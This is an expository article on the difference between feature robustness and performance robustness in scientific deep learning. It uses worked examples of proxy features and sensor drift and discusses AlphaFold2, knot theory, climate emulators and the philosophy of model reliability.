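# Feature robustness and performance robustness of deep learning models in science

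## The two kinds of robustness

Deep learning is a family of methods for fitting very large adjustable functions, called deep neural networks, to data. Scientists use these networks to classify, measure and search data that are too plentiful or intricate for people to go through by hand. Anyone who relies on such a model needs some assurance that it will keep working when a laboratory replaces an instrument, when samples come from somewhere else, or when someone retrains the network. Engineers and philosophers call this property robustness.

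A scientific model can be robust in two ways. It has performance robustness if the accuracy of its predictions stays within a stated tolerance across a stated range of changes. The second kind, feature robustness, concerns the properties of the input that the model uses to reach its output, which are called features. A model has feature robustness if, across a stated range of changes, it relies on the same features and they stay tied to the phenomenon being studied, such as protein binding or particle decay.

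A model can have one kind of robustness and lack the other. A network may predict correctly for years while relying on a quirk of the recording equipment, but one that uses the right physical quantity may start to fail because the sensor measuring it has drifted.

### Deep networks and what scientists do with them

A deep network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers. The input x might hold the brightness of each pixel in a microscope image, or the energies that a particle detector recorded. The network passes x through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers that reach it and then applies a simple fixed function to every sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, layer k computes

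h_k = σ(W_k h_(k−1) + b_k), with h_0 = x.

Here W_k is a table of weights, b_k is a list of offsets, and σ is the fixed function. The network can approximate very complicated relations because of σ, without which any number of layers would reduce to a single round of weighted sums. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

The network's parameters are learned from data rather than set by hand, which makes this machine learning. The Particle Data Group (2026), the collaboration behind the standard reference review of particle physics, describes machine learning as the use of algorithms that find patterns in data and make predictions without explicit programming. In the most common arrangement, researchers collect examples with known answers, or labels, such as images marked by whether they show a tumour cell. The network starts with random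 parameters and produces a probability for each possible label. A loss function turns its errors into a number. A usual choice is the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

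This procedure does not specify which properties of the input the network should use. The network can learn to use any property that lowers the loss, whether it comes from the tumour or the microscope.

To evaluate a network, researchers split their data into three sets before training. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters and the validation set to choose among designs and settings. They hold back the test set until the end, and the share of test cases that the network labels correctly is its test accuracy. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is only about 0.7 percentage points. But this error reflects only the chance variation in which cases end up in the test set. It assumes that future cases will come from the same source, so it does not show how accurate the network will be on data from a different hospital, telescope or year.

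Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, described deep learning as the best available method for interpreting brain scans, detecting planets around distant stars, modelling particle interactions and predicting protein folds. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) dates the first deep learning papers in particle physics to 2014, two years after AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous by sorting photographs into a thousand classes. Those papers used networks to select interesting collisions and to identify the origin of jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision.

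Older kinds of machine learning had already helped in the search for the Higgs boson by separating rare decays from common processes that leave similar traces in the detector. According to a review of the Higgs measurements cited by Physics World, reaching the same sensitivity without machine learning would have required between 15% and 125% more data. These methods contributed to a search that people designed for a particle already described by theory. According to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, deep learning had not yet, as of August 2026, given physics a landmark discovery or a new capability on the scale of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

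A long-standing complaint about deep neural networks is that they are black boxes. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, identify two sources of this opacity. The first is size, since no one can hold millions of parameters in mind and follow the calculation through. The second, which affects even small networks, is that the weights may not stand for anything physical. A parameter in a traditional physical model usually does, such as a mass or a rate of decay, but a network's weights have no such meaning when training begins, and nothing guarantees that they acquire one. A physicist can therefore know every number in a network and still not know what property of the data it has learned.

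### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science wrote about robustness long before deep learning, and they meant something slightly different by it. In a 1966 paper on mathematical models of populations, the biologist Richard Levins summarized the idea as "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model of a population is false in some way because it omits or simplifies things. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably does not come from any one simplification.

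In 1981, William Wimsatt extended the idea from models to any independent means of detecting something. In 2006, Michael Weisberg set out the procedure for models. The first step is to gather a sufficiently varied group of models that all predict the same thing. The next is to find a structure they share and work out what it corresponds to in the world. The procedure ends with a conditional statement that, other things being equal, if this structure is present, the result will follow. Climate models, for example, differ in many respects, but a great many of them include warming by greenhouse gases as an integral part, and this common core supports the claim that the gases contribute to the warming.

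Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence for an effect when the methods are independent. Suppose that a method reports an effect in 90% of the cases where the effect is real and in 20% of the cases where it is absent. A positive report then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 90/20, or 4.5. If a second method has the same error rates, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, two positive reports multiply the odds by 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. If instead the second method uses the same detector and software and so always repeats the first method's result, its report adds no evidence and the factor stays at 4.5.

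Philosophers disagree about how to define independence in general. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) contrasts two approaches. Bayesian accounts treat independence as a matter of probability, much as in the calculation above. Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account treats robustness analysis as explanatory reasoning, in which a new method is worth adding when it can rule out some rival explanation of the earlier agreement. Schupbach's account is often easier to apply in a laboratory. If two microscopes from the same manufacturer agree, one rival explanation is a fault in the manufacturer's lenses, and a third microscope from that manufacturer will not rule it out.

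Agreement between methods can also be spurious. Schuster and Boge point to case studies in biology and high-energy physics in which several methods agreed where they should not have, which casts doubt on their agreement elsewhere. The remedy is to check that the methods also give different results when applied to things that differ.

When ten deep learning networks trained from different random starting points give the same answer, a researcher might mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations. But the networks share the same training data, so if the data contain a misleading pattern, all ten may use it. Their agreement doesn't rule out that pattern as the explanation for the answer.

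### A general scheme for machine learning

Machine-learning engineers usually test a single model in many different situations, rather than compare many models to see what they have in common. Schuster and Boge observe that in the technical literature, "robust" typically means that a model's outputs do not change when its input changes in certain ways. The input changes that have attracted the most attention are adversarial perturbations, which are very small changes chosen to alter the model's output. This focus is too narrow for most scientific purposes, because the noise in data from an instrument such as a telescope is not chosen to mislead.

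Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote proposed a more general definition in 2023. Something, the target, is robust with respect to something else, the modifier, if changes in the modifier do not change the target by more than a set tolerance. The definition also needs a domain, which is the range of changes to the modifier that count. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance. Then T is robust if

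d(T, T under do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The expression "do(M = m)" comes from the theory of causation and stands for an intervention in which someone sets M to the value m and leaves everything else alone.

For a network that classifies galaxies from telescope images, the target could be its accuracy, the modifier the camera, the domain the three cameras that a survey uses, and the tolerance two percentage points. The claim "this network is robust" is incomplete without all four. The choice of domain is especially important because any model's accuracy would drop on some possible data.

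The words "for every m" make the standard strict. If accuracy falls by three points on a single camera, the galaxy network is not robust, even if astronomers hardly ever use that camera. An average over cameras, weighted by how often each is used, could still look excellent. The "do" adds a second requirement, that only m changes. If a diagnostic network does worse at a second hospital, the scanner may be the cause, but the patients probably differ too. The comparison shows that performance is not robust to a change of hospital, but it doesn't establish that a change of scanner alone would lower it.

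Schuster and Boge have a reservation about this causal language. Freiesleben and Grote justify it by noting that models run on physical computers, where one can intervene. But robustness analysis also applies to models on paper, where the link between an assumption and a result may be logical deduction, and it sounds odd to say that a changed assumption causes a theorem to change. The objection seems right for Levins's population models, but it matters less for a trained network, because researchers find its accuracy on a new camera by running it, not by deducing it from first principles.

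Insensitivity is not always desirable, because some networks exist to react to slight differences, such as those that search data for unusual events. Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz, in a manuscript that Schuster and Boge summarise, therefore treat deep-learning robustness as insensitivity to only certain kinds of change, which depend on the context. Besides changes to the input, their list includes changes to the network's architecture, overall design, training and test conditions. A 2026 paper by the same three, listed in TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications*, is about the conflict between robustness and model-independence, the degree to which a search avoids assuming a particular theory of what will be found.

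The scheme does not specify the target, so it allows for two kinds of robustness. The target is accuracy in performance robustness and the set of features the model relies on in feature robustness. Feature robustness also requires that these features be tied to the phenomenon, which their staying unchanged does not guarantee.

### Three senses of "feature"

The word "feature" causes much confusion here because people use it for things in the network, in the data and in the world. Yao and Hagar (2024) call these parametric, diagnostic and real-world features.

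A network that predicts which small molecules will bind to a certain protein may contain a unit, or a pattern across many units, whose value rises for some molecules and falls for others. This is a parametric feature. It consists of weights and activations and has no chemical meaning on its own. If the binding molecules in the available data happen to be heavier than the others, and the network's output depends on molecular weight, then molecular weight is a diagnostic feature, which is a property of the inputs that helps to tell the labels apart. A molecule actually binds because its shape and charges fit a pocket in the protein, and this fit is a real-world feature.

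A sentence such as "the network has learned what makes molecules bind" moves from the parametric to the real-world sense because it combines two claims. The first, about the network, is that a certain pattern of activation corresponds to a certain property of the input. The second, about chemistry, is that this property has to do with binding. Studying the network alone cannot establish the second claim.

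The definitions of robustness need the diagnostic sense of "feature", since they concern properties of the input that a model uses. The real-world sense is needed to ask whether such a property belongs to the phenomenon. A property that predicts the label in the available data but does not belong to the phenomenon is a proxy feature, as molecular weight is in the example.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "non-robust features" more narrowly, for features that predict the label on ordinary data but stop doing so under an adversarial perturbation. Such a feature can still be part of the phenomenon, and a proxy can keep predicting the label under every adversarial perturbation tested.

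### The definitions in symbols

Let E be the stated range of conditions, and let e₀ be the reference condition, normally the one under which the researchers collected their test set. Write A(e) for the accuracy of the model under condition e. The model has performance robustness over E, with tolerance ε, if

A(e₀) − A(e) ≤ ε for every e in E.

The inequality limits only losses in accuracy, because a gain is not a problem. A condition can be a new instrument, a new population, or a new round of training. In the last case, A(e) is the accuracy of the retrained network.

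Feature robustness takes more steps to define than performance robustness, because one first has to measure how much the model relies on each feature. One way is to replace the value of feature j with a randomly drawn one, hold everything else fixed, and count how often the model's output changes. Repeating this for every feature on a list and dividing each count by the total gives r_j(e), feature j's share of the model's reliance under condition e. The shares add up to 1. Let Φ be the set of features that belong to the phenomenon. Feature robustness then has two parts.

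*Stability*: ½ Σ_j |r_j(e) − r_j(e₀)| ≤ δ for every e in E.

*Relevance*: the sum of r_j(e) over all features j outside Φ is at most η, for every e in E.

The left-hand side of the stability condition is the share of reliance that has moved from some features to others. It is 0 if nothing has moved and 1 if the model has switched to entirely different features. The relevance condition limits the share of reliance that is on proxies. If η = 0, the model may not rely on proxies at all, a requirement most real models could not meet.

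Neither relevance nor stability implies the other. A network that predicts binding from molecular weight under every condition tested is stable, but it relies on the wrong feature. Relevance without stability can occur when a molecule's shape and charge both affect binding and are closely correlated in the data. One round of training might produce a network that uses mostly shape, and the next a network that uses mostly charge. Both networks satisfy relevance, but a chemist who inspected only the first might conclude that shape was the decisive factor, even though the network's reliance on shape over charge was an accident of training.

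The formulas also have two difficulties. The shares depend on the list of features, and a network may use a property that nobody thought to list. Φ is even harder to specify. Experts can say what belongs in it when a field is well understood, but not in the case of a discovery, because they are still trying to find out whether the new feature belongs to the phenomenon.

Illinois MLP's course notes, *Learning Physics from the Machines*, describe a workflow in which the physicist trains a flexible network, checks that it generalises, examines what information it uses, and translates the answer into a candidate such as an equation, a symmetry or a measurable quantity. The candidate must then be validated separately as physics. The notes reserve the word "discovery" for a testable and humanly understandable law that has survived such independent checks, and describe this outcome as rare. In terms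 of the definitions, studying the network can yield the shares r_j, but membership of Φ has to be established with evidence from outside the network.

### A model that follows the wrong feature

A small example shows how an entirely sound training procedure can produce a model that relies on a proxy. Three laboratories are trying to predict a binary label that is positive in half of all cases. Each case has two features. Feature C belongs to the phenomenon and agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every laboratory. Feature P is a proxy, perhaps a trace of how technicians prepare the samples. It agrees with the label in 95% of cases in laboratories 1 and 2, but in only 50% of cases in laboratory 3, where the technicians work differently. Given the label, C and P are independent, so an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other.

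A team trains a classifier on data from laboratory 1. The two features occur there as follows, on average, in every 1,000 cases.

| | P agrees with the label | P disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| C agrees with the label | 855 | 45 |
| C disagrees with the label | 95 | 5 |

When C and P point to the same label, any sensible classifier will choose that label. Classifiers can reasonably differ only in the 140 cases where C and P conflict. P is right in 95 of these and C in 45, so the odds in favour of P are 19 to 9. The error rates give the same odds. If C points to "positive" and P to "negative", the probability of that combination is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 when the true label is positive and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 when it is negative. Because the labels are balanced, the odds depend only on these two probabilities.

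The most accurate classifier in laboratory 1 therefore follows P whenever the two features conflict. It also matches P when they agree, so C has no effect on the label it chooses. It is right in 855 + 95 = 950 cases out of 1,000, an accuracy of 95%. A classifier that followed C would be right in 900.

A careful team would test the model on data from elsewhere. In laboratory 2 it again scores 95%, and the team could report that an independent site had confirmed the result. In laboratory 3 it scores 50%, no better than chance. A classifier that followed C would have scored 90% in all three laboratories.

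The team has made no mathematical mistake, and more data from laboratory 1 would not help, because it would only strengthen the evidence that P is the better predictor there. Real training does not always find the most accurate classifier for its data, but it tends toward it, and here that is the wrong classifier to learn.

The best estimate in laboratory 1 takes C into account when assigning probabilities to the labels. It gives the chosen label a probability of about 99.4% (odds of 171 to 1) when C and P agree and about 68% when they conflict. A researcher who saw C's influence on these probabilities might wrongly conclude that the model's decisions depend on C. The probabilities are also misleading in laboratory 3, where the model still gives P's label 68% when C and P conflict, although the true figure is 10%.

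Data from a place where P fails would help. If the team pools its data and laboratory 3 supplies more than one ninth of the cases, P agrees with the label in less than 90% of cases overall, and the most accurate classifier uses C instead. This holds only if the input contains no information about where a case comes from. If each laboratory's images have a recognisable grain, for instance, the most accurate classifier will use P in laboratories 1 and 2 and C in laboratory 3, scoring 95%, 95% and 90%.

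### The right feature and a faulty instrument

The opposite failure is more familiar to experimenters. Suppose C comes from a sensor whose readings for positive and negative cases form two bell curves of equal width. The model classifies a case as positive if its reading is above a threshold halfway between the two peaks. If each peak is 1.28 standard deviations from the threshold, the model is right in 90% of cases, the same figure as for C above.

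Now the sensor's calibration drifts, and every reading comes out one standard deviation too high. About 99% of positive cases still land above the threshold, but so do about 39% of negative cases, and the model's overall accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. The model has not changed, and the feature it uses still reflects the phenomenon, so the model remains feature robust even though it is not performance robust.

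A technician can correct the drift by measuring it and subtracting it from the readings, which returns the accuracy to 90% without any retraining. No similar correction would help the model that follows P in laboratory 3, because P carries no information about the label there, and moving a threshold cannot add any. The boundary between the two cases is not sharp, however. If the sensor deteriorates so far that its readings no longer vary with the quantity it is supposed to measure, they are no longer tied to the phenomenon either.

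With a tolerance of five percentage points, the two models supply an example of every combination.

| | Feature robustness holds | Feature robustness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Performance robustness holds | Model follows C, laboratories 1 to 3: 90%, 90%, 90% | Model follows P, laboratories 1 and 2 only: 95%, 95% |
| Performance robustness fails | Model follows C, sensor drifts: 90% falls to 80% | Model follows P, laboratories 1 to 3: 95%, 95%, 50% |

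The model that follows P appears in both rows, which differ only in whether the stated range includes laboratory 3. A team that knows only laboratories 1 and 2 therefore has no sign of trouble. If it chooses between the models by their scores, it will choose the one that follows P, which scores five points higher.

Testing a model under a wide range of conditions does not always reveal a proxy. For example, the classifier that recognises each laboratory's images scores 95%, 95% and 90%, which is within the tolerance across all three laboratories, including the one where P is useless. In two of the three, it still bases every answer on how the technicians prepare their samples.

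## Deciding which kind a scientific use requires

A scientific model needs whichever kind of robustness its users' conclusions depend on. This varies with how they use its output, so the same network can be fit for one purpose and unfit for another. For example, biologists use predictions from AlphaFold2, the 2021 version of AlphaFold, as results, as suggestions for experiments, and as possible clues to how proteins fold.

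### Predicting what researchers can check

If researchers can compare a model's predictions with measurements, they need performance robustness across the cases for which they will use it, but not feature robustness. For this use, it doesn't matter which features produced the predictions as long as they match the measurements, and researchers can see when they stop matching. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) gives the example of identifying galaxies, a task that astronomers understand well but find slow. Accuracy is often sufficient for this task.

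AlphaFold2 performs a task of this kind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take weeks or months, whereas AlphaFold2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence in seconds. The program first collects the sequences of related proteins. According to *Starting at Go*, methods of this type assume that amino acids in contact in the folded protein tend to evolve together, even if they are far apart in the chain. The first part of the network turns these correlations into a map of how pairs of amino acids are related, and the second part turns the map into atomic positions.

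The loss function mainly rewards getting these positions right. Imagine a small set of axes attached to each amino acid i, and let x_ij be the true position of atom j as seen from those axes. If x̂_ij is the predicted position, the main term of the loss is essentially

L = average of |x̂_ij − x_ij| over all i and j.

The loss falls when the predicted shape is closer to the measured one, regardless of how the protein folded. The other terms in the loss reward plausible geometry or the recovery of evolutionary information. In the 2026 conference paper *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge points out that no term concerns the mechanism of folding.

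Biologists usually divide the protein folding problem into three parts: which forces determine the folded shape, how the chain reaches it so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 solves only the third. Boge calls this conscious misalignment, since the developers knowingly trained the network for predictive accuracy although biologists also want to understand folding. He doesn't find it very worrying, because accurate structures are valuable knowledge and the third part requires only prediction. The loss function is therefore an appropriate measure for someone who only needs a structure.

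Someone who relies on a model's predictions still has to know where they are accurate. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, cite two 2021 assessments of AlphaFold2. One attributes its success to a nearly complete library of known single-domain structures (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit), so that new proteins seldom differ much from the training examples. The other notes that AlphaFold2 correctly predicts the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never have that fold on its own or without the iron-containing haem group. The prediction is accurate for the chain inside working haemoglobin but would mislead someone studying the isolated chain.

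Even when predictions can be checked, they may not have been. The public database of AlphaFold structures contains over 214 million, and Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, see little hope of validating them wholesale. Biologists can check a random sample instead. If they check 300 predictions and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the predictions contain one. But the sample has to come from the proteins they care about, because checking only proteins that crystallise easily would tell them little about the rest.

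### Suggesting candidates for later experiment

A model that only suggests what to test next can be much less accurate, because the experiment will show whether a suggestion is right. It needs enough performance robustness to make its suggestions worth testing. Feature robustness is useful but not essential.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives the main defence of this use. It relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. Opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, but Duede argues that it does little harm when the output only guides them towards a claim they then justify by other means.

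One of his examples comes from mathematics. Researchers suspected a link between two ways of describing knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. One description is geometric, and the other is algebraic and includes a number called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so some link probably existed. They then measured how strongly the network's loss responded to each input. Three quantities stood out, and the mathematicians combined them into a new one, the natural slope. Their first conjecture about it had counterexamples, but they corrected it and proved that for every knot K of a large class

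|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) and inj(K) measure the volume and narrowness of the space around the knot, and c is a constant. The proof does not depend on the network, so a fault in the network could not invalidate the theorem.

One might object that opacity did matter, since the mathematicians had to find out which inputs the network was using. Duede replies that they could have found the three quantities by trying different combinations of inputs, and that the proof would have been the same. Duede is right about the justification, but looking at the features gave the mathematicians the suggestion that these three quantities matter, which was far more useful than the suggestion that there is some link.

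Duede's second example, on earthquakes, is less clear-cut. A neural network predicted the locations of aftershocks with a score of 0.85, on a scale where chance gives 0.5, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Seismologists then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified independently of the network, partly because it predicts better than the old one. But its predictive success is independent evidence only if it extends to earthquakes that were not used to train the network or choose the quantities. Otherwise, a quirk in the records could have misled both the network and the people who tested the theory, a weakness that a mathematical proof does not have.

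Later experiments can catch a model's mistakes only among the candidates it picked, because nobody tests the ones it rejected. If a network for finding drugs relies on molecular weight, it may discard every light molecule that binds to the target protein, and no experiment will correct the mistake. Laboratories can guard against this by testing a random sample of the rejects, and they should do so before concluding that no light molecule binds, because that conclusion would treat the network's output as a finding.

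Duede's argument also does not account for how many experiments the laboratory must run. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate molecules bind, and that a network flags 90% of the binders and 5% of the others. It flags about 59 molecules, of which 9 bind, so the laboratory runs between six and seven experiments for each binder it finds. Random testing would take about 100. Suppose the laboratory then moves on to a new family of molecules, in which weight is unrelated to binding. If the network was relying on weight, its picks are no better than random ones, and finding each binder takes about 100 experiments. The network's scores may be as high as before, and the laboratory will notice the problem only after many failures.

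Curtis-Trudel and colleagues analyse this kind of risk with a simple model of when an idea deserves pursuit. Investigating a hypothesis H can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome o has a value V(o) for science and a practical cost C(o), so the worth of pursuing H is

W(H) = Σ_o Pr(o | pursue H) × [V(o) − C(o)].

A network can raise W(H) by leading scientists to hypotheses that are more likely to be correct or would be more valuable if correct, or by reducing the resources needed to investigate them. The last of these alone can change a research programme. If AlphaFold greatly reduces the resources needed to investigate 99 modest questions but not the most interesting one, it may be sensible to pursue the 99.

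Each of these benefits can also be illusory. A hypothesis may seem more plausible than it is, as when AlphaFold confidently predicts a stable shape for part of a protein that has none. It may also seem more fruitful than it is. Scientists may pursue poor ideas because doing so is easy, or neglect slow work that the field will need later. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues think this last worry is behind renewed calls in structural biology to study how proteins fold. The risk is greater if generating hypotheses gets easier faster than testing them does, because untested hypotheses then pile up and laboratories have to choose among them.

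Duede thinks that a model's success on data held back from training is enough to guide scientists in choosing which of its suggestions to pursue. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues consider this account incomplete, because the model may not do as well on the cases where scientists use it. They add that scientists also judge each suggestion against what they already know, and may reasonably pursue a plausible one from a model with a mixed record. This seems a fair description of how biologists use AlphaFold, though background knowledge is less helpful for judging surprising suggestions, which are often the most interesting.

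AlphaFold also shows that the distinction between discovery and justification applies to uses, not models. In a footnote, Duede gives protein structure prediction as a case where scientists treat the output as a finding. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote structural biologists who call AlphaFold's predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Each description fits how some biologists use the predictions. Someone who plans an experiment around a predicted structure can tolerate errors that would be serious for someone who reports the structure as a result.

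### Measuring what nobody can check directly

A use requires both feature robustness and performance robustness when researchers want a model to measure something whose true value they cannot observe, or cannot observe in time. They can test the model's accuracy on cases with known answers, but they also need a reason to think it works the same way on the others. If the model relies on a proxy, they have no such reason, because the proxy may be tied to the label only in the cases they could test.

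As an example from climate projection, Buijsman and Durán discuss a 2018 network that replaced the slow cloud simulation in a climate model. The network learned from the output of a detailed physical simulation and was very accurate on similar test cases, but it failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C, which took temperatures beyond those in its training data. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it failed because it did not represent the physical processes that connect the climate variables.

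The network failed even though its inputs were genuine climate variables rather than proxies. A network can use the right features but learn a relation between them that holds only within the range of its training data, so feature robustness is necessary for this use but not sufficient. The researchers also had a physical simulation of the future climate, which others may lack. Without it, they might not have discovered the failure until the climate had warmed.

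Duede argues that a long record of correct answers is not enough. Training and test data often do not determine which of many equally accurate networks scientists will end up with, and these networks can behave very differently in use. This is called underspecification. In many fields, extreme events are also far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set will lack many of them. Scientists could discard the unsuitable networks if they knew what general rules the networks followed, but the networks' opacity keeps them from learning those rules.

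Scientists rely on other things that they cannot fully check or explain. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. But a telescope works through a physical process in which the object causes the image, and users can find the limits of that process by experiment. Nobody can follow every step of a computer simulation, but people chose its equations and know the principles behind them. Scientists can ask a human expert for reasons. Duede finds that a deep network differs from all three. Its reliability depends on a rule that it acquired in training, which nobody chose and nobody can read from its weights. He still thinks that relying on networks can be justified, and expects the justification to come from new methods, including experiments on the networks themselves.

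*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) takes a different approach, called computational reliabilism. A scientist is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that usually gives true outputs. Nobody has to trace how the algorithm reached them. The evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm, and Durán sorts it into three groups. The first is technical performance, which includes validation against measurements and tests on unfamiliar data. The second is scientific practice, which includes using established theory and expert knowledge to build the algorithm. The third is social, and includes replication and debate. People trust microscopes for a similar mix of reasons.

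On this view, validated performance can be enough, but a high score alone is not. Durán's main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions, and the network was about 95% accurate. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that they were justified in believing its outputs, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any sound account of it.

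The random-label test could not have detected a proxy either. If the two groups of photographs had differed in some irrelevant way, such as how people posed, the network could have used that difference to reach 95% accuracy. Randomizing the labels would also have removed the link between pose and label, so accuracy would still have fallen to chance.

Computational reliabilism works well for the face classifier. No established theory connects any facial feature with criminality, so one can reject the network without knowing which features it uses. The classifier that scored 95% in laboratories 1 and 2 by following a trace of sample preparation is a harder case, because a competent team could have produced it by standard procedures. An expert would object to the classifier's reliance on the trace, but would have to discover it first. Durán nearly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that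 explanations of a network could show whether it takes account of scientifically relevant features.

Buijsman and Durán also acknowledge that the theory does not specify how to combine the various kinds of evidence, or how to find the range in which a model is reliable. This is a serious gap for a climate scientist who needs to know whether the range ends at 4 °C of warming. They cite John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, who set a stricter standard in 2019, arguing that trust in simulations should rest on established theoretical principles as well as on empirical evidence and good engineering. That standard would exclude many networks. It would be more workable to accept external evidence but require that some of it concern the features, at least when nobody can check the outputs.

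### Learning about the phenomenon from the model

Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, argues that when scientists try to explain a network, they ultimately aim to understand the phenomenon. This use requires feature robustness. If a biologist wants to learn from a network why certain molecules bind, the features are the result, so a network that relies on proxies gives the wrong answer however well it predicts. Accuracy still matters, since a network that predicts badly has probably not found anything. But the network doesn't have to be accurate on every instrument or in every hospital, because the biologist can learn from one that works in only one laboratory.

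Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that scientists need to understand less of a network than one might think, because the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles with one that was meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces. The two networks are of much the same type and about equally opaque. Doctors already have strong evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to their understanding. We learn little from the second because the supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial.

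Sullivan adds that the required evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. She would require more evidence before accepting the second network's results, because theories that read character from faces have been used to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world. She also notes that researchers have to verify that a network actually uses its supposed reasons before comparing those reasons with the world, and higher stakes call for stricter verification.

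This second requirement matters because evidence about moles in general does not establish which parts of an image a particular network uses. The network could be using an ink mark that a doctor drew beside a suspicious mole, since the mark is also in the photograph. Buijsman and Durán report a related criticism by Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart. Sullivan supports her view with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move house when too many of their neighbours belong to another group. The neighbourhoods end up segregated even though nobody set out to segregate them. It doesn't matter whether one runs the model on a checkerboard or a computer. But Schelling knew the model's rule because he wrote it, whereas scientists have to find out the rule in a deep network.

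Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, develops the comparison. Schelling's model is a toy model, an extremely simple and unrealistic model of something real. It ignores the cost of moving and institutional racism, yet it shows how segregation could come about. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Sullivan argues that deep networks can work the same way despite their complexity. A network need not resemble the phenomenon as long as scientists can translate facts about it into true claims about the world, much as people who know that a photograph's colours are inverted can still learn from it what someone looks like. This requires two translations, one from the network's weights to features that people can understand and another from those features to the phenomenon.

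The comparison is helpful but supports only modest claims. To say that a feature might explain binding, a chemist needs to know that one accurate network relies on it. To say that it does explain binding, the chemist needs both parts of feature robustness, stability and relevance. If retraining produces a network that relies on a different feature, the chemist has two possible explanations and no reason yet to prefer either. Sullivan accepts that most networks give only how-possibly explanations unless outside evidence strengthens the link between the network and the phenomenon, and that scientists may not know the right translation.

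AlphaFold2 can help test these ideas because it may have learned something about the physics of folding, even though its developers did not train it to explain folding. In theory, a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that the network had learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence. They use "energy" loosely, since the function gives its best scores near the protein's real shape and broadly tracks how probable each shape is, but does not compute thermodynamic free energy.

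If they were right, AlphaFold2 should be able to tell good shapes from bad ones without evolutionary information. To test this, they gave it a single protein's sequence, with no related sequences, and a decoy, which is a candidate structure that might be nearly right or badly wrong. They entered the decoy as a template, an input that normally holds the known structure of a related protein. They left the decoy's sequence blank because they had noticed that a matching sequence made the network overconfident, and they removed most of the side-chain atoms, which could have revealed the sequence. They scored each decoy by multiplying the network's two confidence measures by the similarity between the decoy and the network's output structure. They included the similarity because the network can change the decoy, and its confidence applies to the changed version.

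They tested this on 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. For each method, the table gives the average rank correlation between its scores and the decoys' true quality (1 is a perfect ranking) and the average quality of its top-ranked decoy (1 is a perfect match to the real structure).

| Method | Rank correlation | Quality of top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2, without evolutionary information | 0.925 | 0.933 |
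| DeepAccNet, a network designed to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, an energy function designed by people | 0.760 | 0.901 |

Without decoys or related sequences, AlphaFold2's predictions for these proteins had an average quality of only 0.408. Roney and Ovchinnikov conclude that the network can recognise a good shape but needs evolutionary information to find one among the astronomical number of possibilities. They also used the network's confidence to guide a search for better shapes, again without related sequences. The search substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins, although it sometimes got stuck on poor shapes.

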